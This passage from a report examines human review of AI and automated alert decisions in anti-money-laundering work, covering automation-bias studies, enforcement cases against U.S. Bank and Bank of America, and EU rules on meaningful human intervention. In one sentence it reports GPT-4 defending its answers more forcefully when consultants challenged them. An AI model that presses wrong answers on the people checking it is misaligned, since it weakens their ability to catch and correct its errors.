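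*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports how AI advice changed medical experts' judgments. The experts first judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers but made 38 right ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

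*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average performances in standard deviations.

"When combinations of humans and AI are useful", a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. That gap was 0.27 in tasks that required a choice between fixed options, as most alert reviews do.

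The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

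The AI in those experiments was mostly not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 newer papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on less data, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

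These averages cover very different tasks and cannot predict results at a particular bank. They also come mostly from people who had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical participant worked through 30 cases in one session without practice, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers afterwards.

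When people received explanations but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. When they received both, it did better by 0.30, but the uncertainty range is −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues point out that none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

Giving people and AI separate parts of the task may also help. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations with some division of labour did better than others, although this too is only a correlation. Huyut proposes a similar division for sanctions alerts, in which a rule compares dates and a model judges names. A person could take the part that needs outside knowledge, such as judging whether a customer's explanation makes sense for her trade.

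### Wrong advice and fluent reasons

Automation bias can make a reviewer follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. According to gentic.news' *Wharton Study*, participants in one experiment followed an AI's answers 92.7% of the time when the answers were right and 79.8% of the time when the answers were wrong. Participants' accuracy was 45.8% without the AI and 31.5% when it gave wrong answers. Access to the AI also made them more confident, even when it was wrong.

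Experts doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts perform tasks that matched their jobs, and the studies among the nine that did the same found a much weaker effect. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the West Point military academy also had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on an identification task.

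In the largest experiment that included finance staff, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, so their experience did not protect against biased advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

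AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which auditors used a data analysis that contained a warning sign of fraud. Of those who had developed the analysis themselves, 54% said more work was needed, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. An analyst who receives an LLM's finished summary is in much the same position as the auditors who inherited the analysis.

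Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Illinois CPA Society (2026) reports that auditors who discounted good AI-supported advice from specialists became more willing to accept aggressive estimates from a client's management. A bank that only urges its analysts to distrust an LLM could increase the number of overrides without improving their quality.

The most direct evidence on how fluent reasons affect people's decisions comes from outside finance. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people evaluated ideas with an LLM's recommendation, either alone or with written reasons. Those who read the reasons followed the model more, particularly when it recommended rejecting an idea. Some of those recommendations were wrong, so these evaluators rejected more good ideas. A convincing argument for clearing an alert could similarly lead a fraud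 analyst to follow a wrong recommendation, but the experiment did not test that.

Other research suggests that the effect of explanations depends on how easily people can check them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and one in which they reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with solving the problem unaided. An analyst can check "The customer was born in 1961 and the listed person in 1984" against the file in seconds, but checking "The activity is consistent with the customer's business" may take as long as checking the whole alert.

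Reviewers also need a motive to read the AI's explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and saw an AI's predictions of default on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. An analyst whose bonus depends on the number of alerts she closes might likewise skip explanations that would slow her down.

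Questioning the model is a poor substitute for checking the file. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to validate GPT-4's output. The harder they challenged an answer, the more forcefully GPT-4's replies defended it.

Direct evidence from compliance staff is scarce. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a literature review, identifies the human side of money-laundering review as a research gap. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments with generative AI but have no results yet. It is therefore uncertain how often analysts accept an LLM's wrong verdict on an alert, and a bank would have to measure this among its own staff.

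### Remedies for weak review

*Trusting the Tool* cites experimental research in which judging a case before seeing the model's answer reduced over-reliance on the model. This does not eliminate the problem. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all judged first and still gave up 38 correct answers.

Another advantage is that the bank can store both the analyst's first judgement and her final one. Once it learns the right answer, it can count how many of her changes were right. The drawback is that each review takes longer, because she has to read the whole file and not just a summary. A bank could limit the extra time by hiding the model's answer only on a random sample of alerts and on those where a miss would be most serious.

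Feedback on outcomes has weaker support, because the evidence from Berger and colleagues is only correlational. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they normally receive periodic feedback on their mistakes, which the experiment did not provide. With that feedback, they might have learned to use the explanations better.

Banks cannot always provide such feedback. If an analyst approves a fraudulent purchase, the card's owner will probably dispute it, but an analyst who declines a legitimate purchase may never learn of the mistake. Money-laundering analysts learn even less, since a suspicious activity report may never lead to a case. Feedback based only on known outcomes could therefore teach analysts to avoid the errors that are later discovered and ignore the others.

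Planted test cases can fill this gap, because the bank knows the right answer in advance. It can add invented alerts to an analyst's queue, some with wrong model verdicts and some with right ones, and count how often she overturns each kind. If she corrects 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate is about 22% to 40%. A sample of that size is enough to identify an analyst who approves nearly everything. None of the experiments described here tested whether planted cases also make analysts more careful. Analysts may learn to recognise planted cases if they look different from real alerts.

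A second reviewer can help or harm, depending on how the bank combines the two opinions. Suppose two reviewers each have the rates from the earlier example and make their mistakes independently:

| Rule for changing the model's answer | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| One reviewer | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| Either of two reviewers can change it | 51 | 88 | 86.3% |
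| Both reviewers must agree | 9 | 2 | 90.7% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree on a change turns a loss of accuracy into a small gain but leaves 91 of the 100 errors uncorrected. Letting either reviewer change the answer makes the loss larger but corrects the most errors, so it may suit sanctions alerts, where misses are very serious.

Reviewers' errors are rarely independent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that two judgements with correlated errors do not confirm each other. Two analysts who read the same LLM summary may well make the same mistake, and the behaviour of auditors who inherited an analysis suggests that people are less critical of work they receive from others. The second reviewer should therefore start from the original records without seeing the first verdict. This roughly doubles the review work, and a bank may already be short of reviewers, as U.S.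 Bank was when it capped its alerts to match its staffing.

A supervisor's attitude may also matter. According to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, tools that seemed sophisticated swayed auditors' judgements in one experiment. The effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had paid too little attention to signs of a misstatement. Such a warning is easy to give, but it might stop working if analysts heard it every day.

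### Accountability and the right to contest a decision

Supporters of human review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together* (2025) describes human involvement in AI decisions as a normative and political choice, which a society might make even if machines could do all the oversight. If a bank closes a customer's account, she may want a person to hear her case and answer for the decision, whatever the average error rate. None of the experiments measured whether review gave people that.

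This argument is stronger for some kinds of review than for others. Someone who handles a complaint can hear the customer's explanation and see documents that the model never had. Her changes are therefore more likely to be right, so review may improve both accountability and accuracy. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) argues that real lending cases are often too complex for automated models alone, and that the knowledge of front-desk staff and risk analysts is essential.

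An analyst who approves a hundred LLM decisions an hour learns nothing new about the customers, so her signature only records who is to blame if a decision is wrong. Customers would probably be better off if she spent that hour investigating complaints and checking a sample of the model's decisions.

Wrong overrides can also harm customers, even when the review provides accountability. In the example, the reviewer overrode 45 right answers, and some of those overrides could have stopped innocent customers' payments. If a bank keeps this review for accountability, it should count such cases and be able to justify them to the customers affected.

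## U.S. Bank: alerts limited by the number of reviewers

Reviewers can judge only the alerts that reach them. At U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, managers limited the number of alerts to what a small team could investigate. Its parent company later agreed to pay $613 million (U.S. Bancorp, 2018). The alert limits ended in 2014 and did not involve an LLM, since the bank's monitoring software only scored transactions and applied rules. But the same problem can arise wherever a person has to review every alert.

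### How the bank capped its alerts

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Statement of Facts*, which U.S. Bancorp accepted as accurate, describes how the limits worked. The software, SearchSpace, had two main tools. Security Blanket scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. Queries was a set of rules for detecting particular signs of suspicious activity.

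On the vendor's advice, the bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of an alert for all activity above a fixed score. With a quota of 500, the threshold is the 500th-highest score. If a bank's business doubles and its mix of customers stays the same, that threshold rises, and some activity that would once have raised an alert no longer does. U.S. Bank cut its quota from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though it was growing.

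In internal memos, the bank usually justified the cuts as a way to free investigators for the Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But it had only 22 Queries and capped the alerts from the six that usually produced the most. For several Queries on wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013, the wire report flagged over 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

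In 2012, the bank had 32 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. In 2010, staff had proposed a database of subpoenas and other legal demands for customers' records, which they expected to add 340 alerts a month. The head of the AML team replied that the database was not practical until he had the staff to handle the alerts.

### What the tests found and what managers knew

The bank could use a below-threshold test to check whether its limits were too tight. In this test, investigators review a sample of items that narrowly failed to raise an alert. If many of them warrant a SAR, the threshold is too high.

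By October 2009, investigators had tested 47 such items and filed SARs on 17. The AML head's memo gives the rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that the rates for four Queries had averaged between 30% and 80% over the previous year.

The AML head sent the 2009 result to the chief compliance officer, warned that a regulator could use it to argue for more alerts, and asked to discuss staffing. He got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators.

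In about April 2012, the bank stopped the tests, mainly because they kept finding reportable activity that it lacked the staff to investigate. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because he knew that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, could ask for the minutes. He wrote instead that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. That claim was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed it.

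A new AML head then ordered staff to end the Security Blanket quota. In February 2013, they replaced it with fixed scores chosen to produce about as many alerts as before, and the monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. The limit still came from the old quota, though it now looked like a judgement about risk. The caps on Queries remained until 2014. The chief compliance officer told the new AML head that the OCC knew about the limits, and he deleted them from a presentation for the chief executive.

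Even an alert that reached an analyst did not always get a proper review. In 2011, cash withdrawals triggered an alert on an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom a jury later convicted of money laundering. The analyst sent questions to the branch, where an employee hesitated to contact such a valuable customer. As a 30-day deadline approached, the analyst closed the alert without waiting for an answer or filing a SAR. A banker later replied but did not explain the withdrawals.

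### The look-back and the penalties

The OCC put the bank under a consent order in 2015. The bank then had to reanalyse six months of transactions without the old limits and with wider coverage. The reanalysis produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 SARs, covering $719 million in transactions. About one alert in 11 led to a SAR, a lower rate than in the below-threshold tests, probably because those tests sampled only the items closest to the threshold.

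Prosecutors charged U.S. Bancorp with two felonies but deferred the charges for two years, according to their press release, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. They set a penalty of $528 million. FinCEN imposed $185 million and the OCC (2018) $75 million. The total was $613 million, less than the sum of these penalties, because some payments counted towards more than one. FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent the violations.

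### When capacity sets the threshold

A shortage of reviewers can lead a bank to raise its alert threshold. Suppose a bank has 20 reviewers. Each spends 12 minutes on an alert, so in an eight-hour day the team can review 800. The software raises 1,200 a day. The bank can leave 400 unread each day, cut reviews to 8 minutes, raise the threshold until only 800 alerts remain, or hire ten more reviewers.

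Suppose that 24 of the 1,200 alerts are true, and that reviewers catch 90% of true cases when they spend 12 minutes on each alert but only 70% when they spend 8. Suppose also that the 400 alerts the software scores lowest contain only 3 true cases, while a random 400 would contain 8 on average.

| Choice | Alerts reviewed | True cases among them | True cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire ten more reviewers | 1,200 | 24 | 21.6 |
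| Raise the threshold | 800 | 21 | 18.9 |
| Cut reviews to 8 minutes | 1,200 | 24 | 16.8 |
| Leave a random 400 unread | 800 | 16 | 14.4 |

If the bank can't hire anyone, raising the threshold works best here. The shorter review would do better only if it caught more than 79% of true cases. Setting the threshold by capacity can therefore be a sensible way to use scarce staff. OCBC's analysts did much the same by investigating only their model's highest-scoring customers. They confirmed most of those alerts, so more mules may have scored just below the cut-off.

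Raising the threshold also hides the shortage of reviewers. Leaving 400 alerts unread each day creates a backlog of 2,000 in a working week, which managers and examiners can see. After the threshold rises, the bank's figures show 800 alerts raised and 800 reviewed, but not the three true cases below the threshold.

### Estimating misses below the threshold

Below-threshold testing reveals some of these losses. The bank groups items below the threshold into score bands, and investigators work a random sample from each band as they would ordinary alerts. If a band contains 1,000 items and 30 of a sample of 100 warrant a SAR, the bank is missing about 300 reports in that band, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 220 to 400.

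The bank can use the rate to decide whether to lower the threshold, by the same rule that determines when a review is worth its cost. At a rate of 30%, reviewing the band is worthwhile if a missed report costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a review, provided that reviewers recognise every reportable case.

A test of one band provides no information about lower bands or activity that the software never scores. U.S. Bank let non-customers send money through Western Union at its branches, and SearchSpace did not monitor those transfers. In 2012, transfers by non-customers made up about half of the bank's 1.1 million Western Union transactions.

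An LLM that clears alerts acts as a second threshold, so a bank would need to test below that threshold too. The cleared alerts that need the closest examination are those the model came nearest to escalating. The model's stated confidence does not reliably identify them, so the bank could group cleared alerts by their original monitoring scores instead. It could also review a random sample of all cleared alerts to look for mistakes the model made with high confidence.

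Investigators should work without seeing the LLM's verdict, to limit automation bias. The bank has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Before the first test, it should decide what miss rate will make it escalate more alerts, and arrange for someone outside the monitoring team to receive the results. U.S. Bank's tests worked, but the managers who received the results were able to ignore them and then end the tests.

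### The Bank of America penalty

In October 2026, American authorities penalised Bank of America for failures that partly resemble U.S. Bank's. *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Jones Walker, cites the $1.2 billion penalty to illustrate the risks of "overreliance on automated monitoring", but the findings that regulators and other commentators describe point at least as much to a shortage of investigators.

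The bank admitted the facts and violations in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). The OCC had already found, in its *Consent Order* of December 2024, that the bank lacked appropriate thresholds for deciding when alerts should lead to an investigation and had too few resources for investigations. The bank neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026) gives more detail on FinCEN's findings. The bank's own validation reports had repeatedly flagged reportable activity below the threshold. Yet in 2021 the bank made changes to its system that lowered risk weights overall. It stated the aim as "case load reduction" and described some loss of SARs as "permissible". When it finally lowered its thresholds, it expected to need about 750 more staff.

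The new settings uncovered nearly 8,900 missed reports on about $4 billion in transactions, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). The bank expected the settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month. If all 750 new employees were investigators, each would handle about 21 a month, or roughly one per working day. At that rate, a full investigation takes far longer than the 12-minute review in the example, so even a small rise in escalations can require many more people.

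The OCC's 2026 findings also concerned staffing, according to *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026). In 2024, 200,000 alerts had no assigned investigator. Between 2019 and 2023, the bank never escalated 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity its system captured. Crowley and Priamursky write that the system followed fixed rules and that it is unclear whether the bank used AI.

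One of their examples does support Jones Walker's reading. Once an analyst had cleared an alert as a false positive, the system automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria. A single wrong clearance could let many payments through without review. In that case the bank relied too much on automation, although a person would have made the original error.

Bank of America said it had invested billions of dollars in technology and dedicated thousands of employees to fighting financial crime, according to ETV Bharat's *US Hits Bank Of America With $1.2 Billion Fine* (2026). The OCC's 2024 order requires the bank to test its thresholds regularly and have them independently validated. The bank must also document the key facts behind each decision not to file a SAR, which American rules do not generally require.

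### Whether automation relieves the shortage or hides it

An LLM could ease the shortage in the invented bank. Suppose it reads all 1,200 alerts, clears 1,000 and escalates 200. The 20 reviewers can spend half their day on the escalated alerts, at 24 minutes each, and the other half checking 400 of the cleared ones. If the LLM cleared 2 of the 24 true cases, reviewers who catch 90% would find about 20 of the 22 it escalated and perhaps one more in the checks, which is better than any other option without new staff. If it cleared 8, they would find about 14 of the 16 it escalated and perhaps 3 in the checks, which is fewer than the 19 they would find if the bank raised the threshold instead.

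Suppose the bank sees only 200 escalated alerts a day and cuts the team to five. Each alert still gets 12 minutes and there is no backlog, but nobody has time to check the alerts the LLM clears. The bank would be in much the same position as U.S. Bank after it stopped its tests.

An automated triage system at Community Federal Savings Bank in New York closed some alerts that needed further review, according to a *Consent Order* that the OCC (2026) announced in May 2026. The system had faults in its logic, data and methodology, and it closed "a very high percentage of all ingested alerts". The OCC also found that staffing and independent testing were weak, and ordered an outside review to look for unreported suspicious activity.

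The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The OCC did not describe the system as AI, publish the number of wrongly closed alerts or find that the bank had used the system to make up for its weak staffing. The case shows that clearing alerts automatically can hide missed suspicious activity, but it does not show that a staff shortage caused the misses. Enforcement cases are also poor evidence of how often automation works well, since regulators publish them when something has gone wrong.

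How much an LLM can help depends on why reviewers are overloaded. In U.S. Bank's look-back, about 91% of the alerts led to no report, so a reliable model could have saved investigators much time. Investigators reviewed almost none of the 57,000 customers flagged in June 2013, and a model could have read those customers' files. But 30% to 80% of the items just below the threshold deserved a SAR. A perfect model would have escalated those items, so U.S. Bank would still have needed more investigators.

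## European Union law: which decisions need human intervention

From 10 July 2027, the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will require "meaningful human intervention" in certain decisions about customers, however few reviewers a bank has. It overlaps with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions about people, and the AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk.

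### Article 76(5), clause by clause

Article 76(5) lets a firm adopt decisions that result from automated processes, or from processes involving AI, on three conditions. These conditions apply to decisions made by a simple rule as well as by an LLM, so a bank can't avoid them by choosing an interpretable model. They also seem to apply when an analyst decides after reading an LLM's summary, because AI formed part of the process.

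Under the first condition, the system may process only data that the firm obtained under Chapter III of the regulation, which deals with customer due diligence (identity checks, the purpose of the account and the continuing monitoring of its use). The payments and invoices of Harbour Tiles, the invented importer discussed earlier, would qualify. A warning from another bank might not, because the rules on sharing such information are in Chapter VI. On a literal reading, an analyst's LLM could not process the warning, although the analyst could consider it herself. A bank could reply that it received the warning to carry out its Chapter III duties, one of the purposes for which the regulation allows sharing.

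Whether a bank may train a model on customers' data is a separate question. Roussos and Hajduk (2025), in *Harnessing AI for AML/CFT*, argue that a bank probably can't justify this training as a legal obligation, because no law explicitly requires it to use AI. They think the bank could rely on its legitimate interests instead, but only after rigorously weighing them against the customers' rights.

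The second condition requires meaningful human intervention in any decision:

- to enter into a business relationship, or to refuse to enter into or maintain one
- to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one for somebody who has no continuing relationship with the firm
- to increase or decrease the extent of due diligence on a customer.

The intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. The list includes decisions in the customer's favour, so opening an account needs human intervention just as refusing one does.

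The text does not say when the person must intervene. On a strict reading, a person must check each listed decision before it takes effect. The words "any decision" and the aim of ensuring the accuracy of "such a decision" support this reading. On a looser reading, it is enough that a person can step in, for example when a customer complains. The regulation's preamble supports the looser reading because it says firms should be able to adopt automated individual decision-making as set out in the GDPR. This permission would mean little if a person had to check every decision.

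The strict reading seems stronger for the listed decisions. Customers can already challenge decisions under the third condition, so requiring human intervention only after a complaint would add little. The preamble also cannot override the article, and its permission is still useful for decisions that are not on the list. The practical objection is the cost of human review. Nonnemann writes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that large financial institutions can no longer realistically review every customer or transaction by hand.

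The third condition gives the customer the right to receive an explanation of the firm's decision and to challenge it, except in relation to a SAR. The regulation does not specify who must hear the challenge or how quickly. These rights belong to "the customer", which would normally include a company such as Harbour Tiles, but the article's title refers only to personal data, so companies may have to argue that the rights cover them.

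Article 73 makes the explanation harder to give because it prohibits a bank from telling a customer that it has assessed her transactions for signs of crime, even if it never filed a report. Suppose a bank investigates Harbour Tiles and files no SAR, but closes the account because the risk is too high. The company can ask for an explanation because the exception for reports does not apply, but a full answer would reveal the investigation. The regulation does not specify how the bank should reconcile the two duties. The preamble describes an indirect remedy, in which the customer asks the data protection authority to check whether the bank handled the data lawfully. The authority can tell the customer the result without revealing the suspicion.

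### Four decisions under the regulation

| Decision | Human intervention | Explanation and challenge | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an account | Required | Yes | How much the bank may reveal if it suspected crime |
| Lowering due diligence | Required | Yes | Whether a person must approve each change or only the rule behind it |
| Clearing a sanctions alert | Not listed | Of little use, since the customer benefits | Whether clearing the alert is part of a decision to accept or keep the customer |
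| Filing a SAR | Not listed | No | How closely the compliance officer must check the report |

Refusing to open an account is the clearest case of a decision that needs human intervention. In tests, TikTok Pay's screening agent, ARIA, decided most cases without asking an expert. A European firm could not refuse an applicant on such a verdict without human intervention. The LLM could judge whether the applicant matches a watchlist entry and a person could approve the refusal, but a reviewer who saw only the word "match" could hardly ensure that the refusal was accurate.

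The list also includes lowering due diligence, which could involve a large number of decisions. Suppose a bank recalculates the risk scores of 100,000 customers every night, and 1% of them move into a category with more or fewer checks. If a person spends five minutes on each change, the bank needs about 83 hours of review a day, or ten full-time reviewers. The article covers decisions that result from automated processes and requires human intervention in each listed kind. This wording weighs against an argument the bank might make, that people made the decision when they approved the scoring rule and the software merely applies it. The bank could reduce the work by recalculating scores less often or ignoring very small changes.

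Whether clearing a sanctions alert needs human intervention depends on where the alert arises. Clearing an alert about a new applicant leads to a decision to open the account, and that decision needs human intervention. A payment by an existing customer is not an occasional transaction, so the article does not clearly require a person to look at an alert about one. An alert about an existing customer's identity is the hardest case. The list refers most naturally to refusing to maintain a relationship, but it could also be read to cover decisions to maintain one, as when a Bank of Scotland reviewer misread the news about a sanctioned customer and the account stayed open. On that wider reading, a person would have to examine every alert that might lead to closing an account.

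The list of decisions that need human intervention includes neither filing a SAR nor deciding not to file one. Article 69 involves a person in filing because the compliance officer must send the report, but it does not say how much of the report the officer must check. A bank could therefore let an LLM clear money-laundering alerts without breaching this part of the regulation, as long as clearing them did not change the customer's due diligence or count as a decision to keep the customer. The regulation is clearer about protecting customers from wrong restrictions than about catching money laundering that an LLM misses, and a launderer whose alert is wrongly cleared has no reason to challenge the decision.

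The rules on outsourcing may matter when a bank buys its LLM from a vendor. Article 18 forbids a bank to outsource decisions on a customer's risk profile or on whether to accept a customer, or the approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious activity. It also forbids outsourcing the reporting of suspicions, with a narrow exception for companies in the same group. It is debatable whether a bank that adopts a vendor model's verdicts has outsourced the decision. If the bank has outsourced a permitted task, it must be able to show the supervisor that it understands the rationale behind the provider's activities, which is difficult when the provider won't disclose how its model works.

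### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

For decisions not on the list, the GDPR may still require human intervention. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An LLM's decision to block a customer's rent payment might have such an effect, while a decision to clear an alert about her would not harm her. Article 22 protects only individuals, so Harbour Tiles could not rely on it.

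There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A bank would probably say that Article 76(5) is such a law. But the customer could reply that its safeguards are insufficient, because its intervention condition does not cover the blocked rent payment. The GDPR's preamble supports her argument, because it includes a right to human intervention among the safeguards that automated decisions should have.

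A bank may also argue that Article 22 does not apply because an analyst made the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan after receiving the applicant's SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

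The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender could have said that a person made the decision, and SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, could have denied making one.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose LLM scores applicants for a bank. If the bank refuses almost everyone the model flags, the vendor may be making an automated decision, even though a bank employee signs each refusal. How the judgment applies is less certain when the bank produces the score itself, because no second company is involved. The question would then be whether the employee's approval is enough to keep the decision from being "solely" automated.

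The most useful test comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Under them, human involvement must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the same standard applied to Article 76(5), an analyst who saw only an LLM's summary, or whose manager discouraged overrides, would probably fail it. Both texts use the word "meaningful", but the guidelines interpret the GDPR and do not bind a court reading the later regulation.

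A low override rate is weak evidence that review is nominal. Suppose an LLM is right 99% of the time and a careful reviewer corrects 30% of its errors, making no other changes. She would change about 3 decisions in 1,000. In a sample of 200, she would have a 55% chance of changing none, and her record would then look the same as that of a reviewer who approved everything unread. The planted cases described earlier would distinguish the two reviewers much faster.

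In a 2025 judgment about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice said that the GDPR also requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied when it used someone's data to reach an automated result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual checks that Torres and colleagues used for money-laundering alerts.

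In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make it easier for a bank to rely on the contract exception, but it would not remove the conditions in Article 76(5), which is part of a different law.

### What AMLA and the European Banking Authority expect

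The Authority for Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism (AMLA), a new EU body, now issues guidance on anti-money-laundering rules. It published draft guidelines on monitoring customers in June 2026. AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) describes them as core principles for financial firms and other businesses that must look for money laundering.

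The draft allows software to close alerts. According to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, a law firm's summary, firms should close alerts automatically only if automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk. This condition is somewhat circular when the same LLM does the analysis and closes the alert, because an alert appears to qualify if the model misses the suspicious activity. A firm would therefore still need to check a random sample of the closed alerts.

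CMS also reports that firms must be able to explain to supervisors what their AI tools do, how they work and what they produce, and that having such a tool does not prove that monitoring works. A firm that materially changes its analytical methods should follow a documented transition and validation process. Replacing one LLM with another would presumably count as a material change. According to A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026), firms should have effective human oversight of analytical tools where appropriate under the draft.

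Neither summary includes a definition of "meaningful human intervention". AMLA wrote the draft guidelines to explain Article 26, on monitoring, not Article 76(5). The consultation closed in early September 2026, and CMS expects the final guidelines in the last quarter of the year. Until AMLA or a court gives more guidance, a cautious bank has to plan for the strict reading.

Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation, objected that AMLA had ignored the position of customers and had designed the draft around large banks. It called for a complete ban on the use of automated risk profiling to fight crime, by firms as well as public authorities. It cited reports of discrimination by banks, and a Dutch audit that, by its account, found no evidence that banks' anti-money-laundering work is effective. It also cited a Dutch state commission's advice that the government stop data-driven profiling, which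 Privacy First extended to banks. The foundation conceded that large firms may need automated systems, and a ban would leave open how a big bank could monitor millions of payments without them.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, takes a more permissive view. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reports interviews with two EBA officials in May 2026. Ruta Merkeviciute, the head of digital finance, said that people should check results such as credit assessments at several points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. Alain Otaegui, a policy expert, said that the technology to fully automate identity checks already exists and that banks may use a high degree of automation, but that they must keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop".

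A minimum standard of human-on-the-loop supervision may be too little for a decision to open an account once the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation applies. The interviews are not binding guidance, and the EBA handed its anti-money-laundering role to AMLA at the start of 2026. But Merkeviciute's advice to place checks along the chain makes practical sense. If one LLM gathers the evidence, a second judges it and a third writes the reasons, a reviewer at the end will struggle to notice a document that the first LLM left out.

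The officials' reasons for wanting a person involved also differed from the regulation's. Merkeviciute was partly worried that AI could produce false positives in fraud detection. But in *The Role of Technology in Enhancing Financial Crime Prevention*, Scicluna (2026) writes that European supervisors increasingly see AI as a tool for managing financial-crime risk, including by reducing false positives. Both can be right, because the number of false positives depends on the model and the threshold.

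In October 2022, the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled in a dispute over modern monitoring methods between the online bank bunq and its supervisor, the Dutch central bank. Roussos and Hajduk write that the ruling paved the way for banks to use AI in monitoring risk. The tribunal applied Dutch law as it stood almost two years before the EU adopted the new regulation, so the ruling can support the use of models but does not settle what a reviewer must do when a model recommends closing an account.

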